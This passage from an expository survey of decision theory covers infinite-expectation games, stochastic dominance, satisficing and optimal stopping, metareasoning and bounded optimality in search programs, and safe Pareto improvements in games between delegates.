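Lauwers and Vallentyne, whose theory combines relative expectations with an idea of Kenny Easwaran's, respond by giving up the principle. Something other than payoffs and their probabilities must then matter to a rational choice, and Meacham finds it hard to see what that could be for someone who cares only about money.

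Meacham instead rejects step 3. An agent may have no preference between an exchange and nothing without regarding them as equally good, like the person who could not rank the army against the priesthood. "Double or Two minus St. Petersburg" is unranked against nothing. Replacing the 2 in Double or Two with 0 makes the exchange clearly worse, but it is still unranked against nothing. So two exchanges can both be unranked against nothing without being equally good. This reply seems better because it gives up only the assumption that lack of preference carries over from one pair to the next, which already failed for incomparable options.

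A third response is to cap utility, so that none of these games can arise. Nover and Hájek object that nothing in decision theory justifies any particular cap.

Meacham's own theory sorts each option's payoffs from worst to best and compares them at the same position in the two lists. It compares the worst tenth of one option's probability with the worst tenth of the other's, and so on up. Altadena then beats Pasadena by 1 whichever coins they use, and the big bet beats the small one by 2/3. Meacham accepts the odd consequence that the theory forbids swapping the St. Petersburg game for a fair chance to double the winnings or lose them, although for each n that swap is fair. The theory still leaves some pairs unranked, such as doing nothing and a fair toss between receiving a St. Petersburg payoff and having to pay one.

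### Weak expectations

The Pasadena game can be given a value based on its average payoff over many plays. For an ordinary gamble, this average almost certainly settles down to the expected utility. The average for the Pasadena game never settles, because payoffs large enough to throw it far off keep occurring, though they become rarer. In *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), Easwaran points out that the average still converges in a weaker sense. For any margin, however small, the probability that the average is within that margin of 0.69 approaches 1 as the number of plays grows.

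The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of about 0.69, and the Altadena game has one of about 1.69. By this measure, playing Pasadena is better than doing nothing, and the choice of coin makes no difference.

Easwaran later developed a related method that ignores gains and losses above a certain size, then raises the cutoff. The Pasadena payoffs never shrink in size from one toss to the next, so this method adds the products in their original order and also gives 0.69. The method requires an argument for cutting off gains and losses at the same size, and Meacham reports that Easwaran is agnostic about it because he has no such argument.

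Some games have no weak expectation, and it isn't clear that weak expectations should guide a single choice. *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (Alexander, 2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. The average over a million plays matters to a casino, but someone who will play once needs a further reason to care about it.

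### Building a ranking from dominance

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, takes a different approach that is closer to proof. He starts from a few comparisons that are hard to deny and adds rules for deriving others. The first comparisons come from a strict form of dominance, in which one option is better than another if it is better in every state. He then adds conditions under which the agent should be indifferent between two options. If A is better than B, and the agent should be indifferent between B and C, then A is better than C.

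Under one indifference rule, two options are equally good if their states can be paired so that paired states have the same probability and give the same outcome. For example, a prize for heads on a fair coin is as good as the same prize for an even number on a fair die. Altadena on the silver coin is therefore better than Pasadena on the gold coin, because it dominates Pasadena on the silver coin, which is as good as Pasadena on the gold coin.

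The other rule covers trade-offs. Two options are equally good if the first is better by some amount in certain states, the second is better by the same amount in certain others, and the two sets of states are equally probable. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure 4 and a bet that gives 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Neither option dominates the other. But the bet is as good as a sure 5, because it is better by 5 on heads and worse by 5 on tails, and a sure 5 dominates a sure 4. So the agent should take the bet. Comparing expected utilities would give the same answer, but this proof doesn't require calculating them.

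Easwaran shows that, with numerical probabilities and utilities, these rules reproduce every comparison between options of finite expected utility and add many comparisons between options whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. He also has to prove that the rules never require indifference where dominance requires a preference. He uses the strict form of dominance because the ordinary form, which allows ties in some states, can conflict with some indifference rules when there are infinitely many states.

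The ranking remains incomplete. Further rules may fill some gaps, and others may be permanent, but a later rule never reverses an earlier comparison. An agent can therefore act on the comparisons it has already proved without waiting for the rest of the theory.

### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

Easwaran's dominance and correspondence rules, without the trade-off rule, give stochastic dominance if the states can be divided finely enough. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of utility, and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose A pays 10 on heads and 5 on tails, while B pays 4 on heads and 9 on tails. B is better on tails, so A does not dominate it state by state. But A stochastically dominates B, because A gives an even chance of 10 or 5, while B gives an even chance of 9 or 4.

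Hardly anyone would defend choosing a stochastically dominated option, but a rule that forbids only this seems far too weak to guide choice alone. It doesn't rank a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives above a 51% chance of saving 10, because the second option is more likely to save at least 10. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that the rule is much stronger for an agent that cares about the total value in the world. Such an agent is very uncertain about everything its choice doesn't affect, and this background uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominate the other.

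An agent can choose between a sure 4 and a bet that pays 10 or 0 on a fair coin flip. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, because the sure 4 is more likely to pay at least 4, but only the bet can pay more. Now suppose the agent's total also includes a background value that is independent of the choice. This value follows a Laplace distribution with an average distance of 20 from zero, so its density peaks at zero and falls by a constant percentage with each unit away from it. The chances of reaching various totals are then as follows.

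| Total of at least | With the bet | With the sure 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| 0 | 59.8% | 59.1% |
| 4 | 51.9% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 40.2% | 37.0% |
| 30 | 14.8% | 13.6% |

The bet has a better chance of reaching these levels and every other level. If the background is wide and smooth, its probability density f hardly changes over a range of 10 units. The bet's advantage in the chance of reaching a total x is then roughly f(x) times the difference in expected value, which is positive for every x.

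Stochastic dominance here depends on both the width and the shape of the background. If the background lay only 10 units from zero on average, the bet would be slightly more likely to leave the total below −20, and dominance would fail. With a normal distribution (a bell curve), no width would be enough, because the tails thin out so fast that at very low totals the bet's payoff of 0 outweighs its payoff of 10.

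Long shots are much harder to justify this way. Suppose the choice is between a sure payoff of 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million, which has an expected value of 10. With a Laplace background, the long shot stochastically dominates only if the background lies about a million units or more from zero on average. A larger prize does not lower that requirement. Tarsney counts this as an advantage. He thinks that we should usually maximise expected value, that a rational person may still decline a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff, and that stochastic dominance separates these cases without an arbitrary cutoff.

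The rule still leaves many choices unranked. Someone who cares only about tonight's winnings has little background uncertainty, so the rule allows them almost any attitude to risk. Tarsney also assumes exact probabilities, which an agent facing Ellsberg's urn doesn't have. It is also strange that uncertainty about distant events, which the choice cannot affect, should determine whether a bet is required or merely allowed. Tarsney admits that this seems implausible at first but defends it. The table makes it less mysterious, because the agent cares about the total.

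### Games that may not be hypothetical

Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that, even if nobody ever plays the Pasadena game itself, anyone who wants to maximise the expected total value of all lives, whenever they occur, may face something like it in every decision. If an option includes even a tiny probability of a game with an undefined expected value, the option's expected value is undefined too.

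Wilkinson's model of the far future is a gamble whose expected value is undefined. Life spreads to clusters so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and it is uncertain whether life in them will be good or bad on average. Enormous totals in either direction are unlikely, but still too likely for the expected value to exist. The model may well be wrong, since growth may have a physical limit or a single event may be able to destroy every cluster at once. But Wilkinson's argument requires only some positive probability that the model is right, so the effective reply is to deny that every conceivable future deserves a positive probability, or to put a limit on how much value there can be.

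Stochastic dominance can rank the options in some of Wilkinson's test cases, since it doesn't require an expected value. It favours saving a child today if the distribution of far-future value stays the same, because saving the child adds the same amount to every possible total. It also favours a political campaign that makes good futures more likely and equally large bad ones less likely. It cannot rank an action that makes human survival more likely, because survival raises the chance of both very good and very bad totals.

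Wilkinson argues that many existing extensions of expected value theory also fail to compare the options people face, particularly when an action changes the present, the chance of survival and the quality of the future at once. A utility function that flattens out at both extremes would restore the comparisons, but it would make the agent sensitive to risk. Wilkinson argues that such a function is unnecessary because a stronger extension can rank the options while remaining neutral about risk.

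## Satisficing and deciding when to stop comparing

All the rules so far compare options with one another, so the agent has to know what its options are. Someone selling a house often doesn't, because buyers turn up one at a time and each may want an answer before the next arrives. The seller can still compare each offer with a fixed standard and take the first one that meets it.

In 1955 Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, suggested that people often decide this way when a choice is complicated. Simon, an economist and political scientist, thought the expected-utility model demanded too much of them. They would have to foresee every possible outcome of every option, put a definite value on each, rank those values consistently and attach definite probabilities. He saw no evidence that anyone could do this, or did, in a choice of any complexity. His alternative works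 as follows:

1. Set an aspiration level, which divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. The house seller might set it at 15,000 dollars.
2. Examine the options one at a time, in whatever order they come.
3. Take the first option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.
4. If satisfactory options are easy to find, raise the level for later choices. If they are hard to find, lower it or look for new kinds of option.

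By the following year Simon was calling this "satisficing". The third step requires proving that an option meets a threshold, which can take far less computation than proving that it is the best. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ lines of play. He looked instead for a move that led to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replied, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of the two positions he tried. B* search, by contrast, has to show that a move is at least as good as every rival. An agent that acts only on a proof that its goal will be met also satisfices.

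Satisficing also works for goods that have no common measure. Someone choosing a job can set minimums for salary, climate and prestige without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. But a large gain on one count cannot make up for falling slightly short of the minimum on another. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes a traveller who wants a hotel room under 150 dollars, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. She rejects an excellent room at 100 dollars because it is six miles away, then books a barely adequate one near the top of her price range.

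### When a threshold is optimal

Suppose offers for the house are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller pays 0.02 to see each one. If the seller holds an offer of r, the next offer will improve on it only if it lies above r. The expected improvement is

$$\int_r^1 (x-r)\,dx = \frac{(1-r)^2}{2}$$

Another look is worthwhile while its expected gain exceeds its cost of 0.02. The two are equal when (1 − r)² = 0.04, so r = 0.8. The seller should accept any offer of 0.8 or more and reject anything lower.

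Here, looking one step ahead is enough to decide when to stop. The expected improvement from another look never increases, because the best offer seen so far never gets worse. If one more look isn't worth taking now, no later look will be either.

With a threshold of r, the seller sees 1/(1 − r) offers on average and accepts one worth (1 + r)/2 on average. Other thresholds do worse than 0.8:

| Threshold | Average number of offers seen | Average offer accepted | Average result after costs |
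|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

A seller who guesses 0.7 loses very little, while one who holds out for 0.98 spends everything on looking.

In this problem satisficing maximises expected utility, but finding the right threshold required an expected-utility calculation with a known distribution of offers and a known cost. Simon worked out a similar rule for a seller who sets a new acceptance price each day. The best price on any day equals the expected result of rejecting that day's offers and continuing optimally. To find it, the seller needs almost complete information about the probabilities of all later offers. Simon expected real sellers to start with a high price and adjust it in response to the offers they received, without calculating probabilities.

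The optimal rule may not even be a threshold. Radner's *Satisficing*, a lecture from the 1970s, points out that this can happen in fairly simple search problems. Suppose the seller thinks two kinds of market are equally likely. In one, every buyer offers 0.5. In the other, half the buyers offer 0.6 and half offer 1. An offer of 0.5 means that nothing better is coming, so the seller should take it. An offer of 0.6 means that the next buyer has an even chance of offering 1, so the seller should pay 0.02 to wait. The optimal rule therefore accepts 0.5 and rejects 0.6, which is impossible with a threshold.

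Radner was interested in how well satisficing works when nobody has optimised it. He modelled a manager with several activities, each of which tends to improve while the manager attends to it and to decline otherwise. The manager always attends to whichever activity is doing worst, which Radner calls "putting out fires". Suppose each activity gains 3 points a day on average with attention and loses 1 without it, so that each needs a quarter of the manager's time to hold steady. Three activities need only three quarters of the manager's time, and under this policy all three grow by a third of a point a day in the long run. Radner reports that if any way of dividing the manager's time gives every activity a chance of staying above zero forever, putting out fires does too. This is a weaker guarantee than giving them the best chance, but the manager doesn't have to calculate any expected utilities.

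### Deciding how long to deliberate

Calculating the threshold of 0.8 also took time that the seller might have used better. The seller could have guessed a threshold, or spent longer estimating the distribution of offers. Choosing between those options is a further decision that also takes time.

Thorstad illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The saver must choose an amount, a method for choosing the amount, a way to choose that method, and so on without end. If each choice is rational only when a rational choice at the next level supports it, the saver can never begin.

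One response is to study the whole sequence of problems at once. The economist Barton Lipman proved that, under certain conditions, the sequence converges to a limit that includes every level of deliberation, and the rational choice is then the best option in that limit problem. Thorstad objects that reaching the limit typically takes an uncountable number of steps, so the result has little bearing on a person short of time. Jon Elster proposed instead that the agent should stop at some level and satisfice. Thorstad replies that satisficing also requires decisions, such as where to set the aspiration level and in what order to look, and that people often deliberate about these too. Radner accepted that at some level it must stop being useful to assume that anyone is optimising.

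Hansson and Mayer's *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* considers a program that searches for a route and prefers, other things being equal, to do less computing. The program would compute least by examining only the steps on the route it produces. To verify that no better route exists, it has to examine other steps as well. The verified solution is therefore not the best overall, because a program that produced the same route without verifying it would have done less computing.

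Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's approach was to treat a computation as an action with a cost and an expected benefit. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they applied this to game-playing programs. Suppose the move that looks best has an estimated value of α, and the program could study one of its rivals further. Let p(x) be the probability density of the rival's estimated value after that study. The expected benefit is

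$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x-\alpha)\,dx$$

This is the house seller's formula with a different distribution. The benefit comes only from cases where the rival overtakes the current favourite. If the program can prove that no result of a computation would change its choice, the computation has no benefit, even if it would reveal a lot about the rival's value. The program repeatedly performs the computation with the highest net benefit, stops when none has a positive net benefit, and plays the move that then looks best.

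In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, Russell tested a refined version at Othello against alpha-beta search to depth six, with both programs evaluating positions the same way. His program won six games to two. Eight games are too few to measure the difference in playing strength, but his program examined only about 76,000 positions, roughly a sixtieth of alpha-beta's 4.6 million.

The program avoids the regress by using a fixed formula, with statistics from earlier games, to estimate the value of a computation, rather than deliberating about how to estimate it. It treats each computation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald showed that this assumption is untenable in general. *Selecting Computations*, by Hay, Russell and colleagues, gives a simple example of why. Option 1 succeeds half the time. Option 2 succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, and the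 agent thinks these rates are equally likely. The agent can simulate option 2 before choosing. Suppose success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts 0.001 from the payoff.

Suppose the first simulation fails, which lowers option 2's estimated chance of success to 4/9. If the next one succeeded, the estimate would return to 1/2, the same as option 1's, so no single simulation can improve the choice, and a program that looks only one step ahead would stop. But two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 5/9. If the agent plans to run one more simulation, and a second only if that succeeds, it gains about 0.012 on average from a better choice and loses about 0.0014 on average by running the simulations, so it should carry on.

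Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the optimal policy also continues, so the rule may stop too early but never too late. They also proved that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation. In the example, an agent that knew which kind of option 2 it faced would expect 7/12 instead of 1/2, so perfect information is worth 1/12, and the optimal policy runs at most 83 simulations on average.

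A single run has no such limit. Successes and failures may keep balancing, and whenever they do, the agent is back where it started and another simulation is again worth running. An unlucky agent can therefore use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth, without making a mistake at any step.

### Judging the program instead of the act

Hansson and Mayer imagine a general who has to pick one of two colonels to draw up a battle plan. One would produce a brilliant and safe plan in three days, the other a riskier one in under three hours. If both plans were already finished, the general would take the first. But the general has to choose between planners, and if time is short, the second colonel is the better choice.

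Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, apply the same idea to computer programs. They argue that finding the ideal sequence of computations for a decision is often harder than the decision itself, so no real agent can meet that standard. They ask instead which program would do best on a given machine. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility that results from running program l on machine M in a class of environments E. A program is bounded-optimal if it achieves

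$$\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

where L_M is the set of programs that the machine can run. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell explains that he wanted a standard that must have a solution. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them does at least as well as all the others.

Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a simple machine. It has three procedures for making a decision, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. When time runs out, it acts on the best result it has. If it knows the deadline is 6 seconds away, it should run only the 5-second procedure, and if it has 8 seconds, it should run the 7-second one. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure has only a 30 percent chance of finishing in time, so it is worth 0.21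 on average. The 5-second procedure is worth 0.25, and so is a program that runs the 2-second procedure first and then the 5-second one.

The machine never has to work out how long to deliberate, because its designer has settled that in advance for every decision it will face. This ends the regress for the machine but leaves the designer with a hard problem. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve when the range of possible programs is large, so they also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as any other program does on the original machine.

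For the three-procedure machine, one program meets the looser standard whatever the deadline, but it needs a machine four times as fast. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, and keeps doubling the deadline. If there is no deadline and each second of delay lowers utility instead, this program has no rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian solve that by giving it an aspiration level, which makes it a satisficer whose threshold is set by someone who knows how much utility each second loses. The standard in the theory of bounded inductive rationality also applies to an agent's long series of decisions instead of to one decision at a time.

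### When a few comparisons replace a weighted sum

People often compare options by listing their features, giving each feature a weight and adding up the weighted scores. Exact weights can be hard to justify, but sometimes a simpler comparison provably gives the same answer.

Suppose someone is choosing between two flats and cares about being near work, quiet and a balcony, in that order. The weights on these features are w₁, w₂ and w₃, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0. A flat scores 1 for each feature it has and 0 for each it lacks.

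| Flat A has | Flat B has | A's lead in the weighted sum | A is at least as good if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near work, quiet | Quiet | w₁ | no weight is negative |
| Near work, balcony | Quiet | w₁ − w₂ + w₃ | the weights are in the stated order |
| Near work | Quiet, balcony | w₁ − w₂ − w₃ | w₁ is at least w₂ + w₃ |

The first row shows simple dominance, in which A scores at least as well as B on every feature. The second shows cumulative dominance, which is tested by adding up A's score minus B's, one feature at a time, from the most important to the least. If the running total never falls below zero, A's weighted sum is at least as high as B's. In the second row the running totals are 1, 0 and 1.

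To see why this works for any number of features, let dₖ be A's score minus B's on feature k, let Dₖ be the running total d₁ + … + dₖ, and set wₙ₊₁ to 0. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k d_k = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (w_k - w_{k+1})\,D_k$$

Every bracket on the right is zero or more because the weights never increase. If every running total is also zero or more, so is the whole sum. The proof uses the order of the weights but not their sizes. Maximality deals with an unknown probability in much the same way.

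In the third row the running totals are 1, 0 and −1, so the order of the weights isn't enough to show which flat is better. It is enough if the weights are also noncompensatory, meaning that each is larger than all the later ones combined, as with 4, 2 and 1. The chooser can then decide by the most important feature on which the flats differ and ignore the rest. If scores can take more than two values, whether this works also depends on the size of the differences, because a large lead on a minor feature may outweigh a small one on a major feature.

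In *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics* (2013), the computer scientist Özgür Şimşek examined how common these conditions are in 51 natural datasets, using decisions about which of two items scored higher on some criterion. All three were widespread. Simple rules could often match the accuracy of a weighted sum with less information and computation, and occasionally beat it. A weighted sum only estimates which item is better, so a rule that disagrees with it may sometimes be right.

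### Knowingly taking the worse option

Simon's seller stops at a satisfactory offer because looking for a better one would take time and might fail. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote defended a stronger claim, that an act can be right because it is good enough, even when the agent could do better. He imagined someone who asks a satisfactory price for her home because it is enough for her, although she could get more with no added delay or uncertainty.

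Thorstad sides with the critics, who include Ben Bradley, Michael Byron, Tim Mulgan and Philip Pettit. He suspects the example seems plausible only because it is hard to imagine getting a higher price with no drawback, since asking for more usually delays a sale or puts it at risk. If there is truly no drawback, he sees no good reason to refuse the higher price. A seller who wants nothing more for herself could give the extra money to charity. If she thinks the buyer would make better use of it, the lower price is the better option, so she isn't settling for less than the best.

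Someone who maximises expected utility would pick any decent bottle from a shelf of vinegars, because finding the best one is not worth half an hour. Everyday choices like this therefore support Slote less than they seem to. The threshold of 0.8 in the search problem has the same justification. It determines when the seller stops looking, but gives no reason to prefer an offer of 0.8 to one of 0.9 when both are available. Slote's home-seller has a proof that the higher price is better and would save no search time by accepting less, so the case for satisficing as a way of searching does not help her.

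The traveller who passed up the excellent hotel is a harder case. She followed a sensible method, and it led her to a worse room. Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, and many of his successors conclude that such a choice is rational. Thorstad thinks this conclusion hides a mistake. He compares the case to a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Trusting a quick answer may have been reasonable, since quick answers are often right, but the answer is still wrong, and people withdraw it once they see why.

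He proposes judging the method and the act separately, asking whether each was the best available. Satisficing may then be the best way to choose a hotel, because a longer search takes more effort, even though the room it leads to is still the wrong one to book. Some philosophers, including Christine Swanton, retain a form of Slote's idea by treating contentment with enough as a virtue. On that view, the home-seller may have an admirable character even if she should have asked for more.

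## Choosing between games without predicting how they will be played

The house seller could describe later offers with a probability distribution. Someone who has to choose which game other people will play often has nothing comparable, because a game can have several reasonable solutions and no agreed way of choosing between them. The standard example is Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Their utilities, with player 1's first, might be:

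| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

An equilibrium is a way of playing in which neither player can gain by changing only their own action. Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other swerves. In the third, each player dares with probability 1/6, which makes daring and swerving equally good replies. So the game is worth 5, 1 or about 2.67 to player 1, depending on the equilibrium. If each player acts according to the equilibrium they prefer, both dare, and the game is worth −9 to player 1.

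Suppose a mediator offers to toss a coin to decide who dares and who swerves. The toss is worth 3 to each player on average, which improves on the third equilibrium. But a player who expects to get 5 will refuse it, and both players may expect 5. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds that players may misreport their expectations. Even a player who privately expects less than 5 has a reason to claim to expect 5, since this supports their demand that the other driver swerve.

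*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposed a way to improve on such games without predicting how anyone will play them. In its example, two countries want the same desert, where oil has been discovered, and each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A commission can send the military or only a political leader, and can demand the desert or not. Sending the military is better than sending only a leader, whatever the other country does. If both countries send the military and demand the desert, they fight a war worth −5 to each.

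The parliaments don't know how likely war is, but they can jointly instruct the commissions to leave the military at home and to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face a game with the same structure as before. If they would have gone to war, the two unarmed leaders will now make incompatible demands instead, which is actually worth 1 to each country. The values of the other outcomes don't change. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one. Otherwise, a country could cheat by sending its military against an unarmed neighbour.

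### Linking the play of one game to the play of another

An outcome correspondence is an assumption linking how one game would be played to how another would be played. If Π(G) is the outcome that would result from playing game G, a correspondence from G to a second game H has the form

$$\Pi(H) \in \Phi(\Pi(G))$$

where Φ lists, for each outcome of G, the outcomes of H that could go with it. If the list for some outcome is empty, the players never reach that outcome in G.

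Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on two assumptions of this kind:

1. **Players ignore strictly dominated actions.** One action strictly dominates another if it gives the player more whatever the others do. Removing the worse action leaves a game that the players would play in the same way.
2. **Players treat isomorphic games alike.** Two games without strictly dominated actions are isomorphic if one turns into the other when we rename the actions and replace each player's utility v with mv + b, where m is positive. The numbers m and b can differ between players. If the players would reach some outcome in the first game, they would reach the matching outcome in the second.

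The 2021 paper required isomorphic games to have identical utilities, but it already described the version with rescaling as extremely plausible, and later papers use that version.

In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) generalise the idea to any list of games and any set of correspondences. An assignment gives each game on the list one outcome. Game H is a safe improvement on game G if H's outcome is at least as good as G's in every assignment that fits all the correspondences, and a strict one if H's outcome is always better. This is dominance with possible ways of playing in place of states of the world. "Better" can refer to the preferences of one player, or of an outsider who chooses the game. If it means at least as good for every player and better for at least one, H is a safe Pareto improvement.

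A few rules derive new correspondences from old ones. The most useful is transitivity, which links G to K if G corresponds to H and H corresponds to K. Intersection combines two correspondences between the same games, so if one allows only outcomes a and b in H for a given outcome of G, and the other allows only b and c, then the outcome of H must be b. Any correspondence from G to H also gives one from H to G. The other two rules are trivial. Every game corresponds to itself, and any two games correspond under the relation that allows every pair of outcomes.

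### A provably better version of Chicken

Sauerberg and Oesterheld add a third action for player 2, called Concede. If player 2 concedes, player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 0, whatever player 1 does. Swerving gives player 2 either 1 or 3, so it strictly dominates conceding. By the first assumption, the players will therefore play this game as they would play ordinary Chicken.

Concede still matters because it produces a total of 8, while no outcome of ordinary Chicken produces more than 6. The players would like to share the extra 2, but if each expects to get 5, no deal will satisfy both, since that would take a total of 10.

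They can use a token game instead. Each player writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The words have no effect in themselves, but the players have already committed to what they will do in the real game after each combination. They choose these commitments so that a player who would have received v now receives 0.5v + 2.5.

| Written actions (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What the players then do |
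|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays 4 |

Chicken with Concede corresponds to ordinary Chicken because Concede is strictly dominated. Ordinary Chicken corresponds to the token game because the two are isomorphic. By transitivity, Chicken with Concede corresponds to the token game. In every row of the table, the new payoffs are at least as high for both players and higher for at least one. The formula moves each payoff halfway to 5, so a player who would have received 5 still does, and any other player gains.

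The token game keeps a 5/12 chance of a crash, even though the players could agree not to crash, because it needs a bad outcome in the same place as the original game. Suppose that writing "Dare, Dare" also led to 4 each. Writing "Dare" would then be the better choice whatever the other player wrote, so both would write it and get 4. A player who would have received 5 in the original game would be worse off, and the improvement would no longer be safe. The parliaments had to tell their commissions to dread a clash of unarmed leaders for the same reason.

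*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) introduces token games without payments. In its example, two countries dispute a new sea route. Claiming the other country's waters as well is a dominated action, but it can lead to payoffs of 8 and −1. If the countries toss a suitably weighted coin to decide who gets the 8, they can turn an outcome worth 5 and 0 into one worth 5 and 2 on average. These commitments are also easier to enforce than the parliaments' instructions. A court or the other player can see afterwards whether someone kept a promise to act on the papers and the coin, whereas checking that a delegate acted on artificial preferences requires seeing how the delegate made the decision.

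### Which games have such improvements

Whether a token game of this kind exists depends on which outcomes are efficient, meaning that no available outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. A safe Pareto improvement has to leave the payoffs of efficient outcomes unchanged. Each player's new payoff is a straight-line function of the old one, so if two efficient outcomes give a player different payoffs, all of that player's payoffs must stay the same. They must also stay the same if an efficient outcome gives the player a payoff between their highest and lowest, because any other line through that point would lower a payoff above or below it. A few efficient outcomes can therefore rule out such a token game.

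With two players and no payments, a safe improvement always exists if eliminating dominated strategies removes every efficient outcome. If two or more efficient outcomes with different payoffs survive, no safe improvement of this kind is possible. Ordinary Chicken has no such improvement because all three outcomes other than the crash are efficient.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper studies three further powers that players might have. The first is to burn utility, for instance by destroying money. This can help when the straight line requires a combination of payoffs that no available outcome gives. In one example, the new payoffs have to be 5 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, but the players can only find an outcome that pays 5 to each, so player 2 burns 5. For two players, an improvement with burning exists in exactly two cases. Either no efficient outcome survives dominance, or all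 those that survive have the same payoffs, which include one player's highest surviving payoff, and that player has another surviving payoff that can rise. If a game can be improved only by burning, the improvement can benefit only one player.

Payments between players are more powerful because only the total payoff limits what the players can reach. An improvement exists if dominance has removed every outcome with the highest total, as it does in Chicken with Concede. If some of those outcomes survive, an improvement requires one player to receive the same payoff in every surviving outcome with the highest total. That payoff must be the highest or lowest of the player's surviving payoffs, which can't all be equal. These conditions apply to any number of players.

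For example, suppose we change Chicken so that player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring against a swerver. That outcome, worth 6 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, is now the only one with the highest total, 7. It also gives player 1 their highest payoff, so the players can keep that payoff fixed and replace every other payoff v of player 1 with 0.8v + 1.2, which raises −9, 1 and 3 to −6, 2 and 3.6. Player 2 gains nothing, because player 2's payoff of 1 has to stay fixed and lies between −9 and 5. In the original, symmetric Chicken, three outcomes share the highest total of 6 and each player's payoff varies among them, so even payments don't help.

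The third power, trading with an outside bettor, does help in symmetric Chicken. The players sell a contract that pays its holder 24 if both of them write "Dare" and nothing otherwise. If both write "Dare", they swerve instead, which gives them 3 each, and then each pays the holder 12. This leaves them with −9 each, the same as in a crash. After any other combination, they do what they wrote. A bettor who thinks each player will write "Dare" with probability 1/6 should value the contract at 24/36, or 2/3. If the players sell it for that amount and split the money, each gains 1/3 whatever happens. If the bettor's probabilities are right, their expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest possible.

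Selling the contract must not affect how the players play, so they make no further commitments before the sale, the bettor cannot influence them, and the price stays hidden until they have finished. Suppose the bettor thinks every surviving outcome is possible and will pay something for a contract with positive expected value. Then the scheme fails only if all surviving outcomes have the same total and no discarded outcome has a higher total. The bettor is taking an ordinary gamble and needs probabilities, even though the players don't. If nobody will bet, two groups playing separate games can swap contracts instead.

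To see how common safe improvements are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. They calculated the gain in total payoff by assuming that all outcomes left after removing dominated strategies were equally likely.

| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe improvement | Average gain in total payoff |
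|---|---|---|
| Artificial preferences for delegates | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| A single outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| A token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| A single outcome and payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| A token game and burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Artificial preferences and payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| A token game and payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

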